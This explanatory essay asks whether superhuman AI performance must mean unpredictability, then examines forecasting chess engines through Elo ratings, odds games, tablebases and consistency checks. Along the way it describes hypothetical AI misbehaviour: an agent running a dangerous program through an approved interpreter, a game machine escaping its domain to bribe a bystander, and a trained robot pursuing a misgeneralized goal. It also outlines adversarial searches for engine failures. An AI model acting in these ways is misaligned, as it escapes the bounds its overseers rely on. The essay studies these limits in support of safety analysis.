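# Is superhuman performance separable from behavioral unpredictability in AI systems?

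## The argument that a superhuman system must be unpredictable

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems have superhuman performance at a particular task, meaning that they get better results than the best humans by a stated measure, such as games won. The term applies only to that task, so a program can be superhuman at chess and useless at everything else.

According to an argument that predates most of these systems, nobody can foresee what a superhuman machine will do. If that is true without qualification, whoever builds a highly capable system cannot know how it will behave. But the argument may apply only to certain kinds of foresight, in which case at least some systems could be highly capable without being unpredictable.

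Many AI systems contain a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose output depends on the input and on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of error, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. A chess program that uses search tries out moves and replies on an internal board, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best score. Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, worked by search, and top engines now combine search with a neural network that scores positions. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system encounters in training or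 testing and those it encounters in use. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, takes open-ended tasks and can act through tools such as a web browser.

### Vinge's principle

The argument takes its name from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge came to think that extrapolation stops working once minds greater than ours exist.

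*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, states the idea more precisely. In a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. In the standard example, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To write a superhuman chess player, its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its exact moves, at least "without machine aid".

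That last proviso and the word "exact" are both important. The programmers still knew how Deep Blue chose its moves and that it would steer toward positions it scored as winning.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the same thought into a short proof by contradiction. In outline, the proof in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) runs as follows:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person.
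2. A person who can predict those decisions can make the same decisions.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition no person is that smart, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

In step 1, Yampolskiy uses "predict" to mean foreseeing specific actions "precisely and consistently", and grants that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. Suppose a forecaster foresees 95 percent of an engine's moves, with the misses falling independently. The chance of foreseeing every move in a forty-move game is 0.95 to the fortieth power, or about 13 percent. In the other 87 percent of games, the engine plays at least one move the forecaster missed, and one strong move can decide a game. A person could therefore foresee nearly every move and still lose to the engine, so foreseeing most outputs is consistent with the proof.

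Step 3 does not follow from step 2 if the predictor can use a machine. Someone with a copy of the program and an equally fast computer can run the copy and play the move it chooses. That person can now make the same decisions as the engine, as step 2 requires, but is no smarter for having the copy. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry pointed out that one could in principle work through Deep Blue's computations with pencil and paper, but conceded that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. This suggests a second proviso, that the prediction must arrive before the move does.

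Randomness does not rule out this method either. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, but Franco and Gershenson (2026) note in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that the random choices can be treated as extra bits of input. A copy that receives the same bits gives the same output. The more serious limitation is that a copy shows only how the system will respond to one particular prompt or position at a time. This leaves open which inputs the system will receive in the future, and whether some untried input would produce a disaster.

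Step 2 also fails when someone can predict something about a system's behavior but not its exact action. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a working chess program will not move its king five squares, but this doesn't help them choose a good move.

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay that builds on Yampolskiy's work, tries to strengthen the proof using world models, the internal representations an agent uses to anticipate its surroundings. It argues that a more intelligent agent has a better world model, that predicting an agent requires capturing its model, and that an agent with a worse model cannot capture a better one. The essay considers the objection that the weaker agent might compensate with a faster or simpler method of prediction. It replies that such an advantage is conceivable but implausible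 in practice, because the smarter agent will have faced more pressure toward speed and simplicity. It adds that neural networks already run much faster than people.

That answer replaces a proof with a judgment about likelihood, and it is weak against someone who runs a copy of the network, since the copy is as fast as the original. Also, having a worse model of the world does not necessarily mean having a worse model of one agent in one situation. A club player understands far less about chess than a grandmaster but can still predict that the grandmaster will recapture a queen.

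So the proof shows only that a person without a machine's help cannot predict every output of a superhuman system. That is true for chess, but it is a much weaker result than the word "unpredictability" suggests.

### Four separate questions

At least four kinds of foresight go under the name of prediction, and a system can allow some of them while defeating others.

- Output prediction is naming in advance the exact move, command or answer that a system will give.
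- Result prediction is forecasting how well a system will do, such as its win rate or accuracy, without foreseeing its outputs.
- Failure prediction is saying in advance on which inputs a system will go wrong.
- A bound is a guarantee, under stated assumptions, that certain outputs or states will not occur, or will be rarer than a given rate.

Vinge's principle and Yampolskiy's proof are only about predicting outputs. Several critics of Vinge in effect appealed to other kinds of prediction. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected some large-scale results to be foreseeable even after machines overtake humans. For instance, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who proposed setting bounds by ruling things out, starting with whatever the laws of physics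 forbid. It is hard to judge whether either man is right about the far future, but neither approach requires predicting the machine's individual actions.

### Why the result can be surer than the moves

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses that term for being unsure of every step but sure of where the steps lead. It explains this state of mind with a thought experiment about an imaginary player, RandomBlue.

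An observer watches Deep Blue play chess and, before each move, assigns a probability to every legal option. These probabilities can be calibrated, meaning that moves given a 5 percent chance are played about 5 percent of the time. When there are twenty legal moves, giving each one 5 percent is a crude way to achieve this. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to the observer's probabilities. In any given position, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both players' next moves, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

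A toy case shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a position has two plausible moves, A and B, exactly one of which wins, and the observer thinks A wins with probability 0.6. Deep Blue searches deeply enough to find the winning move, so the observer expects it to play A with probability 0.6. RandomBlue, by construction, also plays A with probability 0.6.

Deep Blue always plays the winning move. RandomBlue plays it only if its random draw lands on it, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If a game contains ten independent decisions like this and a player must get all of them right to win, RandomBlue wins about one game in 700, while Deep Blue wins every game. The observer is still as unsure as before about each of Deep Blue's moves.

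A surprising move also affects the observer in opposite ways depending on who plays it. If Deep Blue plays B, the observer concludes that B must be the winning move, but if RandomBlue plays B, the observer still gives B a 0.4 chance of winning and feels encouraged. The two players' choices depend differently on how good the moves are, and a list of move probabilities doesn't show this. The difference comes entirely from the limits of the observer's own calculation. An observer with unlimited computing power would work out which move wins and give it probability 1, so RandomBlue, drawing from that list, would play exactly like Deep Blue.

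Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, made a related point about human chess players in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player who tries to guess Kasparov's next move can only guess the best move he can find, and would guess the same for an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". His belief that Kasparov is the better player instead affects his prediction of who will win. Yudkowsky also describes a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict the turns but is confident of arriving, because the driver knows the way and intends to get there.

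One commenter on the essay found this unremarkable. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter is right that all control systems share this pattern, which makes Vingean uncertainty somewhat less mysterious. A system can reach a predictable end by unpredictable steps without superhuman intelligence, as long as it has a mechanism that corrects for circumstances the observer cannot see.

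Forecasts of outcomes require a reason to believe that the mechanism works and that it pursues the goal the forecaster thinks it does. The commenter's reason in Kasparov's case is his track record, and chess engines have long records of games that make it possible to quantify the forecast. But a track record comes from past conditions, so distribution shift can make it unreliable.

In an essay on what they call the prediction problem, Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine engineers who train a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. The robot becomes good at the task, but when the engineers release it into the world with access to red paint, it starts painting the ground red. Training had instilled a preference for red ground, which nobody could distinguish from a preference for finding the square while the robot was in the labyrinth. The same difficulty applies to any trained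 network whose goal engineers infer from its behavior, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour (2025)* derives bounds on how much such inference can establish. A forecaster who relied on the robot's success rate in the labyrinth would have predicted its results there very well but would not have predicted the failure outside it.

### Rice's theorem and the limits of checking

Yampolskiy supports the case for unpredictability with two results from the theory of computation. One is Rice's theorem, which bears on whether a system's behavior can be bounded. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

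The reasoning goes back to the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm solves it. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a program never outputs the word *launch*. Given any program P, they could write a new program that runs P without showing its output and then outputs *launch* if P finishes. They could then find out whether P finishes by running the checker on the new program. Since no algorithm can determine this for every P, the perfect checker cannot exist.

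Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no single algorithm can decide, for every AI system and every input, whether the system is safe to run. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are pessimistic about prediction, point out that this implies little about any particular system. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator, but engineers can still build reliable calculators because they choose which program to write.

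*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point constructively. Rice's theorem covers "arbitrary" systems, but a designer can start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. The halting problem also doesn't arise for an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs. The question is therefore decidable, but this method is useless in practice, since even a 100-bit input gives about 10^30 cases. Melo and colleagues suggest an approach that needs less computation, in which a second program checks every output and substitutes a harmless default for any it rejects. They acknowledge that the hard part is writing this second program.

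They also note that if a language model can call itself or its tools repeatedly, the combined system may never halt, even though each call to the model does. Franco and Gershenson base their argument on this feature of current AI agents, which pair a language model with a computer that runs the programs the model writes. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. A list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is an interpreter, because the agent can pass the interpreter a dangerous program as data.

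Even so, Franco and Gershenson accept that someone might in principle prove a single agent safe. They prove that any fixed method of certification will miss some safe agents. They also show that safety becomes decidable once an agent has limits on its memory, the size of its values and its running time, as real agents do, but deciding it can still take an enormous amount of work. If an agent remembers the last L values and each value is a whole number from 0 to B, then a tester who can only observe the agent's responses, and who must be right about every possible agent, needs at least (B+1)^L + L − 1 observations. For ten remembered digits, that is just over ten billion. The problem remains hard in the worst case even if the tester can read the agent's code, because it is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

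These worst-case results are an obstacle to anyone who wants to establish, by testing a finished agent of unknown design, that it will never do a certain thing. They are much less of an obstacle to an engineer who is free to choose a design that makes such a proof short. Formal verification relies on this freedom. It is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification (a precise statement of what the system must or must not do) on every input in a stated range.

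In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that if a system can rewrite itself, checking one finite configuration gives no assurance about the next. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one might verify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether the guarantee will survive the next change. The proof again uses Rice's theorem, this time applied to the rule by which the system changes. The proof does not rule out a system that may change itself only in ways that come with a proof, and Gumbau Mezquita lists such schemes as possible but less general. That loss of generality may be too great for a system that learns without limit. The objection does not apply to systems whose weights stay fixed after training.

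Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there is a stronger argument, which covers particular systems as well as the general case. They say an intelligent agent cannot know the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the agent's behavior would stay within some safe set, the agent could run it on itself and learn the result early. They conclude that no such algorithm can exist.

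The argument is weakest where it moves from a single result to a set of results. A chess player who has not yet thought about a position does not know which move she will choose, but she knows it will be legal. An agent can therefore know that its decision will fall inside some set without knowing which member it will be. To reach their conclusion, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would have to show that an agent can never foresee even the limits of its own choices, and they offer no argument for that. They defend their premise as intuitively plausible, but it is plausible only when applied to the exact result.

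### Computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also borrows the idea of computational irreducibility from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Wolfram proposed that for some processes, the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps. If AI systems are like this, nobody can predict their exact outputs without doing as much computation as they do. Irreducibility therefore rules out predicting outputs with less computation, but not predicting them by running a copy of the system, which takes the same amount.

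The argument applies even more narrowly when one doesn't need to predict the exact state. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld experimented with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change color step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. They coarse-grained these systems by replacing blocks of cells with single cells and looking for a new rule to govern the blocks. As *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems (2008)* explains, coarse-graining the starting row and then applying the new rule had to give the same picture as running the original system and coarse-graining afterward. Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules that passed this test, even for some irreducible automata. One of these, rule 110, is a standard example of irreducibility,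 yet it turned into a much simpler and predictable system.

*Prediction (2010)* gives a more familiar example. An office contains about 10^25 air molecules, and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature is easy to forecast.

Coarse-graining discards small-scale detail. An average over millions of outputs, such as an error rate, may well survive, but a single catastrophic command is a small-scale detail and could be lost. Israeli and Goldenfeld's result therefore supports result prediction more than failure prediction. Even for result prediction, it shows only that a coarser description can work for some irreducible systems, and researchers would still have to find the right one for a given AI system.

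### Containment within a domain

People can foresee some things about a system because of where it operates. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or say precisely what it can and cannot do. On the board, a strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice, since it can play moves the novice would never consider. In the wider world the same program is easy to contain, because the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board.

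The novice can be confident without understanding chess because the program can act only by naming a move. Improving its play does not give it other ways to act, so a bound of this kind can hold however strong the program becomes. A general-purpose model that can browse the web and run code has many more ways to act, and a larger share of what it might do is beyond what anyone could imagine. Yudkowsky's extreme case is an agent that wins by using facts its observers do not know. For example, people in the eleventh century would not have recognized a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house.

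Yudkowsky also observes that an agent need not be smarter than people to surprise them. A program that is worse than humans overall can search a part of a rich domain where humans rarely look and find something nobody expected. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this kind. Unpredictable outputs are therefore poor evidence of superhuman ability, and a superhuman system may still be predictable in some ways.

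Very simple, closed domains are an exception to Vinge's principle. A person who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against them. These domains provide no example of a superhuman system with predictable moves, however, because a machine can't play better than a human who already plays perfectly.

It also depends on the domain staying closed. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that manipulates its own transistors to form a radio, connects to the internet, and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The scenario presupposes abilities far outside the game, which nobody expects of a tic-tac-toe program. But the computer is part of the physical world, so a guarantee about what happens on the board holds only as long as the program has no other way to act.

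## Forecasting the results of chess engines

The observer in the RandomBlue thought experiment expected Deep Blue to win but did not know how it would. With real engines, testers can quantify such expectations and find out when they are wrong.

### How an engine picks a move

Two leading free engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, combine search with a neural network in different ways, as Sadmine, Husna and Müller explain in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* Stockfish tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply, and scores the positions where it stops. It then works backward, assuming each side picks its best move. If it finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it stops examining that move. The scores came from handwritten rules until version 12 and now come from a neural network with only four layers, which is small enough to run very fast.

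Leela Chess Zero (Leela) follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela's network is larger and slower. Its main outputs are a probability for each legal move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search adds positions, called nodes, to a tree one at a time, and concentrates on moves that have high probabilities and have scored well so far.

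*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) measured how Stockfish and Leela trade search speed against quality of evaluation. Stockfish had to search about 81,000 nodes per move to match Leela searching 400. With its old handwritten rules, Stockfish needed about 4.1 million.

Running a copy of an engine predicts its exact moves, at least under controlled conditions and when the copy closely matches the original. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues ran Stockfish twice on a single processor thread and got identical evaluations. When they reran another team's older experiment, they got slightly different numbers, which they attributed to a different build of the same version and a different computer.

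### Elo ratings

Players and engine testers measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. D is negative for the weaker player. In a worked example from the Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae*, a player facing someone rated 200 points higher has an expected score of 0.24. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses printed tables instead, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives the formula as a close approximation to them.

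The formula also works in reverse, turning a score into a performance rating. On November 29, 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played Leela, which began most of its games without one of its rooks. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, Leela won 18 of these rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents with an average rating of 2166. That is 22 points from 31 games, or 0.710 per game. Solving the formula for D gives

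D = 400 × log₁₀(0.710 / 0.290) ≈ 155

and a performance rating of 2166 + 155 = 2321. The tables in force since March 2024, published by FIDE (2023), convert a 71 percent score to 158 points, which gives 2324.

Thirty-one games is a small sample. The spread of wins, draws and losses implies a 95 percent interval of about 2220 to 2460, so the last two digits of 2321 mean very little.

Engine developers play far more games. In May 2026, one small change to Stockfish passed a test of 434,784 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026). The changed version won 111,417 games, lost 110,528 and drew the rest, for a score of 50.1 percent, or an advantage of about 0.7 Elo points.

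Stockfish's gains from one version to the next have been fairly regular. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 Elo points over version 16, Stockfish 18 up to 46 over version 17, and Stockfish 19 up to 44 over version 18. A lead of 44 points means an expected score of 56 percent. Someone who knew only the earlier gains could have roughly forecast the latest one without knowing which moves the new version would play differently.

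These gains add up over longer periods. *PAWN* (2026) gives ratings of 2747 for the first Stockfish and 3692 for Stockfish 18. By the formula, the older program would score less than half a point in a hundred games against the newer one.

Such forecasts apply only to the conditions that produced the ratings. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) explains that each community of players calibrates its own Elo scale, so 1800 in one community isn't quite the same as 1800 in another. CCRL (2025), a group of engine testers, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 in its list for Fischer Random chess, where the pieces start in a shuffled order. *PAWN* gives a figure almost 400 points lower for the newer Stockfish 18, but this difference doesn't mean the older version was stronger.

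A single rating may also not describe a player's strength against every kind of opponent. In Jerusalem, Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players and 2321 overall. Leela Chess Zero explains that Leela often allows an early draw by repetition when the opening has gone well for the human. Weaker players took the draw, while stronger ones played on and often lost.

The formula gives no finite rating difference for a perfect score, and a full-strength engine playing humans on equal terms would come close to a perfect score. Handicaps lower the score to a range where it gives some information about the engine's strength.

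### How much a missing piece matters

In an odds game, the stronger player starts with less material. This limits what skill can achieve, because no player can force a win from a position that is lost against correct play. Chess is unsolved, so nobody has proved that White loses when starting without a rook, but few players would doubt it. Graham Laight wrote in the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that an engine with a handicap larger than a rook cannot win, or even draw, unless the human blunders.

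Leela's results at a given handicap therefore depend on how often humans blunder under pressure. In Jerusalem, the humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once. Leela Chess Zero scored the humans' moves with Lichess's accuracy measure, which relies on Stockfish's analysis. No human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 percent, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. Leela kept the positions complicated until the human overlooked something.

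With less time, humans did much worse. In blitz games at rook odds, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. Their ratings averaged 2714, and Leela's score against them gives it a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points above its result in Jerusalem. A forecast for rook odds is therefore of little use without the time limit.

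Even the players who took part misjudged how much the handicap would help. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to Leela at knight odds by 14 to 2, then played another at rook odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected the larger handicap to matter more and was surprised to lose by 9.5 to 4.5. Humans have done better in slow games. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin narrowly won a match at knight odds with a classical time limit, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

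In March 2026 Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds bots, offered $300 to the first titled player to make a plus score over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela would start without its queen, and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that after 300 games at three minutes each, Leela had scored over 86 percent against the strong players who tried, so Kaufman added a second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, but Jeffery Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, won the challenge by 20 points to 14. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and many players reached an endgame a piece ahead but failed to win it.

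That result is for blitz chess. Kaufman, posting as lkaufman, expects the bot to perform several hundred points lower at long time limits. Another forum member, Christopher Whittington, objected that blitz games prove little because players blunder so easily in them. That is a fair objection to using the result as a measure of Leela's general strength, but the result is still good evidence about other blitz games.

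The project's developers were surprised too. Leela Chess Zero's retrospective on two years and a million games says "I don't think anyone imagined" that the bots would beat grandmasters by large margins at rook odds in rapid chess, or that a human would need to be nearly as strong as an international master (the title below grandmaster) to break even in blitz with an extra queen.

At first, however, Leela's ordinary networks played badly with pieces missing, especially a bishop. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network seemed to "hallucinate" the bishops back onto the board and so neglected the weak pawns they would have protected. Because of this distribution shift, strength in normal chess was a poor guide to strength at odds. Volunteers then trained networks for odds games, and *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* also credits a change to the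 search with a major boost.

From hundreds of thousands of odds games, the developers now estimate that a classical match against Leela would be fair for a player rated about 2400 FIDE at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. They also now value a rook in the starting position at about four pawns, rather than the textbook five. The human's extra rook does limit what Leela can do, but people had badly overestimated how well humans would use it.

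### Endgame tablebases

Late in a game, when few pieces remain, it is possible to know the limit exactly. An endgame tablebase is a file that lists every possible position with a given set of pieces, along with its result under perfect play. Programs build it by retrograde analysis, which means working backward from finished positions:

1. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach one that is lost for the opponent.
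3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to one that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The positions still unmarked are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so builders have to compute the smaller tables first. A pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece, so they also need the tables for every piece it could become. Lichess' *Op1* warns that considering only promotions to a queen would save a lot of work but give some positions the wrong result.

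The complete seven-piece tables, which Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished in 2018, cover about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions. A full eight-piece set would cover about 3.8 × 10^16, and Lichess does not expect one any time soon. In February 2026 Lichess published a partial set, which takes up 63 tebibytes and covers positions where a white pawn and a black pawn stand in each other's way on the same file. These make up only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games.

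The same technique has helped researchers solve whole games. *Learning to Play* (2026) lists checkers, awari and nine men's morris, for which the result of perfect play from the starting position is now known. Chess is too large to solve this way, though Deep Blue already used tables for five-piece endings and some six-piece endings.

A program that follows a tablebase can play better than any human and still be highly predictable. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, one position had a single drawing move, a bishop retreat into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this, and anyone can now look it up in a tablebase. The tablebase also bounds the result, since a program that always follows it will never lose a drawn position. Endings covered by tablebases are an exception to Vinge's principle, as is tic-tac-toe.

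The guarantee depends on which rules the table includes. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The seven-piece tables on Lichess account for this, but the new eight-piece tables count moves to checkmate or to a winning capture or promotion, so they can list a position as won when the win would take too long under the rule. Lichess flags this uncertainty to users.

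### Engines compared with perfect play

Researchers can also use tablebases to count an engine's mistakes. Sadmine and colleagues tested Stockfish 15.1 and Leela 0.29 on 17 types of ending, using every position with three or four pieces and a 1 percent sample of those with five. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, for example by turning a win into a draw.

They first switched off the search, so that each engine relied on its network alone. Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47 percent of winning positions and 1.67 percent of drawn ones. Leela's figures were 1.32 and 1.07 percent.

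Error rates differ widely between endings, which the averages do not show. With king and rook against a bare king, Stockfish made no mistakes in 21,959 winning positions. In drawn positions with a queen against a rook, it made mistakes 9.6 percent of the time, and Leela 4.6 percent. A forecaster can therefore learn a good deal from the material on the board about how often each network will fail, even if not in which exact positions.

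Sadmine and colleagues then let the engines search up to 400 nodes in four of the endings where they had differed most. Both engines made far fewer mistakes, but still made some. The researchers ran Stockfish at a rating of 2850, the highest its strength setting then offered. That is well below its full strength, so the comparison may understate Stockfish's ability. Both engine versions date from 2022 or early 2023.

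Slightly older experiments on Leela 0.27 show more clearly which mistakes remain after a search. In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues sorted errors by how many moves away checkmate was. In a hard five-piece ending, even a small search left errors only in positions where checkmate was at least 35 moves away. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew, and Leela needed 12,000 simulations before it stopped choosing the drawing move.

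More recent tests measure endgame play less directly, by how much an engine gains from having the tablebases. An engine that already played these endings perfectly would gain nothing. Stockfish's *Useful data* records that six-piece tables were worth about 20 Elo points to a development version of Stockfish 10 in very fast games. With Stockfish 15, the gain had shrunk to 2.7 points, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. In a newer test of 50,000 games, which Jouni Uski quoted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), Stockfish without tables scored 49.82 percent against Stockfish with them. This deficit of 1.26 Elo points is smaller than the margin of error of 1.46, so it cannot be distinguished from zero.

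In a comment in *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Jörg Oster concluded that engines are now so strong that tablebases no longer make a measurable difference. There may be other reasons. Looking up a position takes time, and Uski found that tables could make play worse until the computer had loaded them into memory. Mistakes in positions that rarely arise also have little effect on the results of whole games. The newer result is good evidence of how often Stockfish wins, but it does not prove that Stockfish plays every six-piece ending correctly.

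### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Most chess positions have too many pieces for any tablebase, and no human is strong enough to judge an engine's evaluations of them. Fluri and colleagues instead compared an engine's evaluations of two positions that must have the same value, which can be done without knowing that value.

Suppose the true value of both positions is v, and the engine gives them the values a and b. The two errors, |a − v| and |b − v|, must add up to at least |a − b|. If a and b differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. This holds whatever v is, but the check doesn't show which evaluation is wrong, and it misses any error that affects both positions equally.

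The researchers applied four such rules to Leela 0.29 with 400 nodes of search. The table's last two columns give the share of tested positions where the evaluations differed by more than 0.1 and by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Rule | Why the value should not change | Positions tested | Over 0.1 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Board transformation | Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
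| Recommended move | The best move keeps the value the position already had | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | A player with one legal move has no choice to make | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | White and Black swap positions, and the turn to move swaps too | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The positions for the first rule were artificial, with eight pieces and no pawns. The other positions came from the middle of master-level games. For the recommended-move rule, the researchers ignored very small differences because an engine's uncertainty naturally falls as the game goes on.

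Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In one master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could now force checkmate. A weak player could see that something was wrong without being able to find a better move.

Contradictions became rarer with more search, but slowly. Under the recommended-move rule, differences above 0.1 occurred in 32.9 percent of positions with a single node, 2.6 percent with 400 nodes and 0.5 percent with 3,200. The last step used eight times as much search and cut the rate to about a fifth. Fluri and colleagues found that the decline was nearly a straight line when they plotted both quantities on logarithmic scales. If that line continued, a thousandfold reduction would take about 6,000 times as much search.

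Stockfish's evaluations were also inconsistent under all four rules. Its rates of inconsistency are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win once its advantage is large enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate.

It is debatable how many of these contradictions are faults. Martin and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had tested Stockfish with similar symmetry rules, using many artificial positions and searching only ten half-moves deep. About 10 percent of the mirrored positions failed the check under the most lenient threshold. The figure was closer to 1 percent for positions from real games, and searching twenty half-moves deep reduced it further. In a sample of 200 real positions, every contradiction eventually disappeared as the search went deeper.

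Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves. Mirroring a position changes this order, and so changes which lines the search has explored when it stops. They concluded that this is a normal property of the search, not a bug. That seems right as an account of the code, but a user who stops the search early still gets a wrong evaluation. At a depth of twenty half-moves, Stockfish gave White a slight advantage in a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, but gave the same side a decisive advantage in the mirrored position. The two evaluations stabilized only after about twenty-five half-moves.

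Random sampling also understates how often someone looking for contradictions will find them. Fluri and colleagues wrote a program that started with random positions, kept those on which Leela contradicted itself most, and repeatedly altered and recombined them. With 1,600 nodes of search, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05 percent of randomly chosen positions. Three runs of the directed search, each examining the same number of positions, found them in 0.2 to 0.5 percent. A failure rate from random testing forecasts the rate on similar positions, but it does not limit what an adversary (a person or program that searches for failures) can find.

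## Unforeseen failures in superhuman Go engines

Ordinary testing and a deliberate search for failures gave far more different results in Go than in chess. An engine much stronger than any human professional lost nearly every game to a program that amateurs could beat.

### Go and KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

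Players call a group dead if it cannot escape capture, and often leave it on the board because no further moves are needed. A group can form a closed ring, or cycle, usually around some enemy stones. A ring is subject to the same rules as any other group, so it is captured when it runs out of liberties.

KataGo is a free Go engine that the programmer David Wu released in 2019. Like Leela, it combines search with a neural network. Its developers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by self-play. It played millions of games against itself, and training adjusted the network to match the moves the search rated highest and to predict the winner.

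In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the best KataGo network of mid-2022 played like a weak professional without search and was superhuman above about 128 visits per move. They estimated that with 512 visits per move, it was over 600 Elo points stronger than the top-ranked human.

### Training an adversary against a frozen copy

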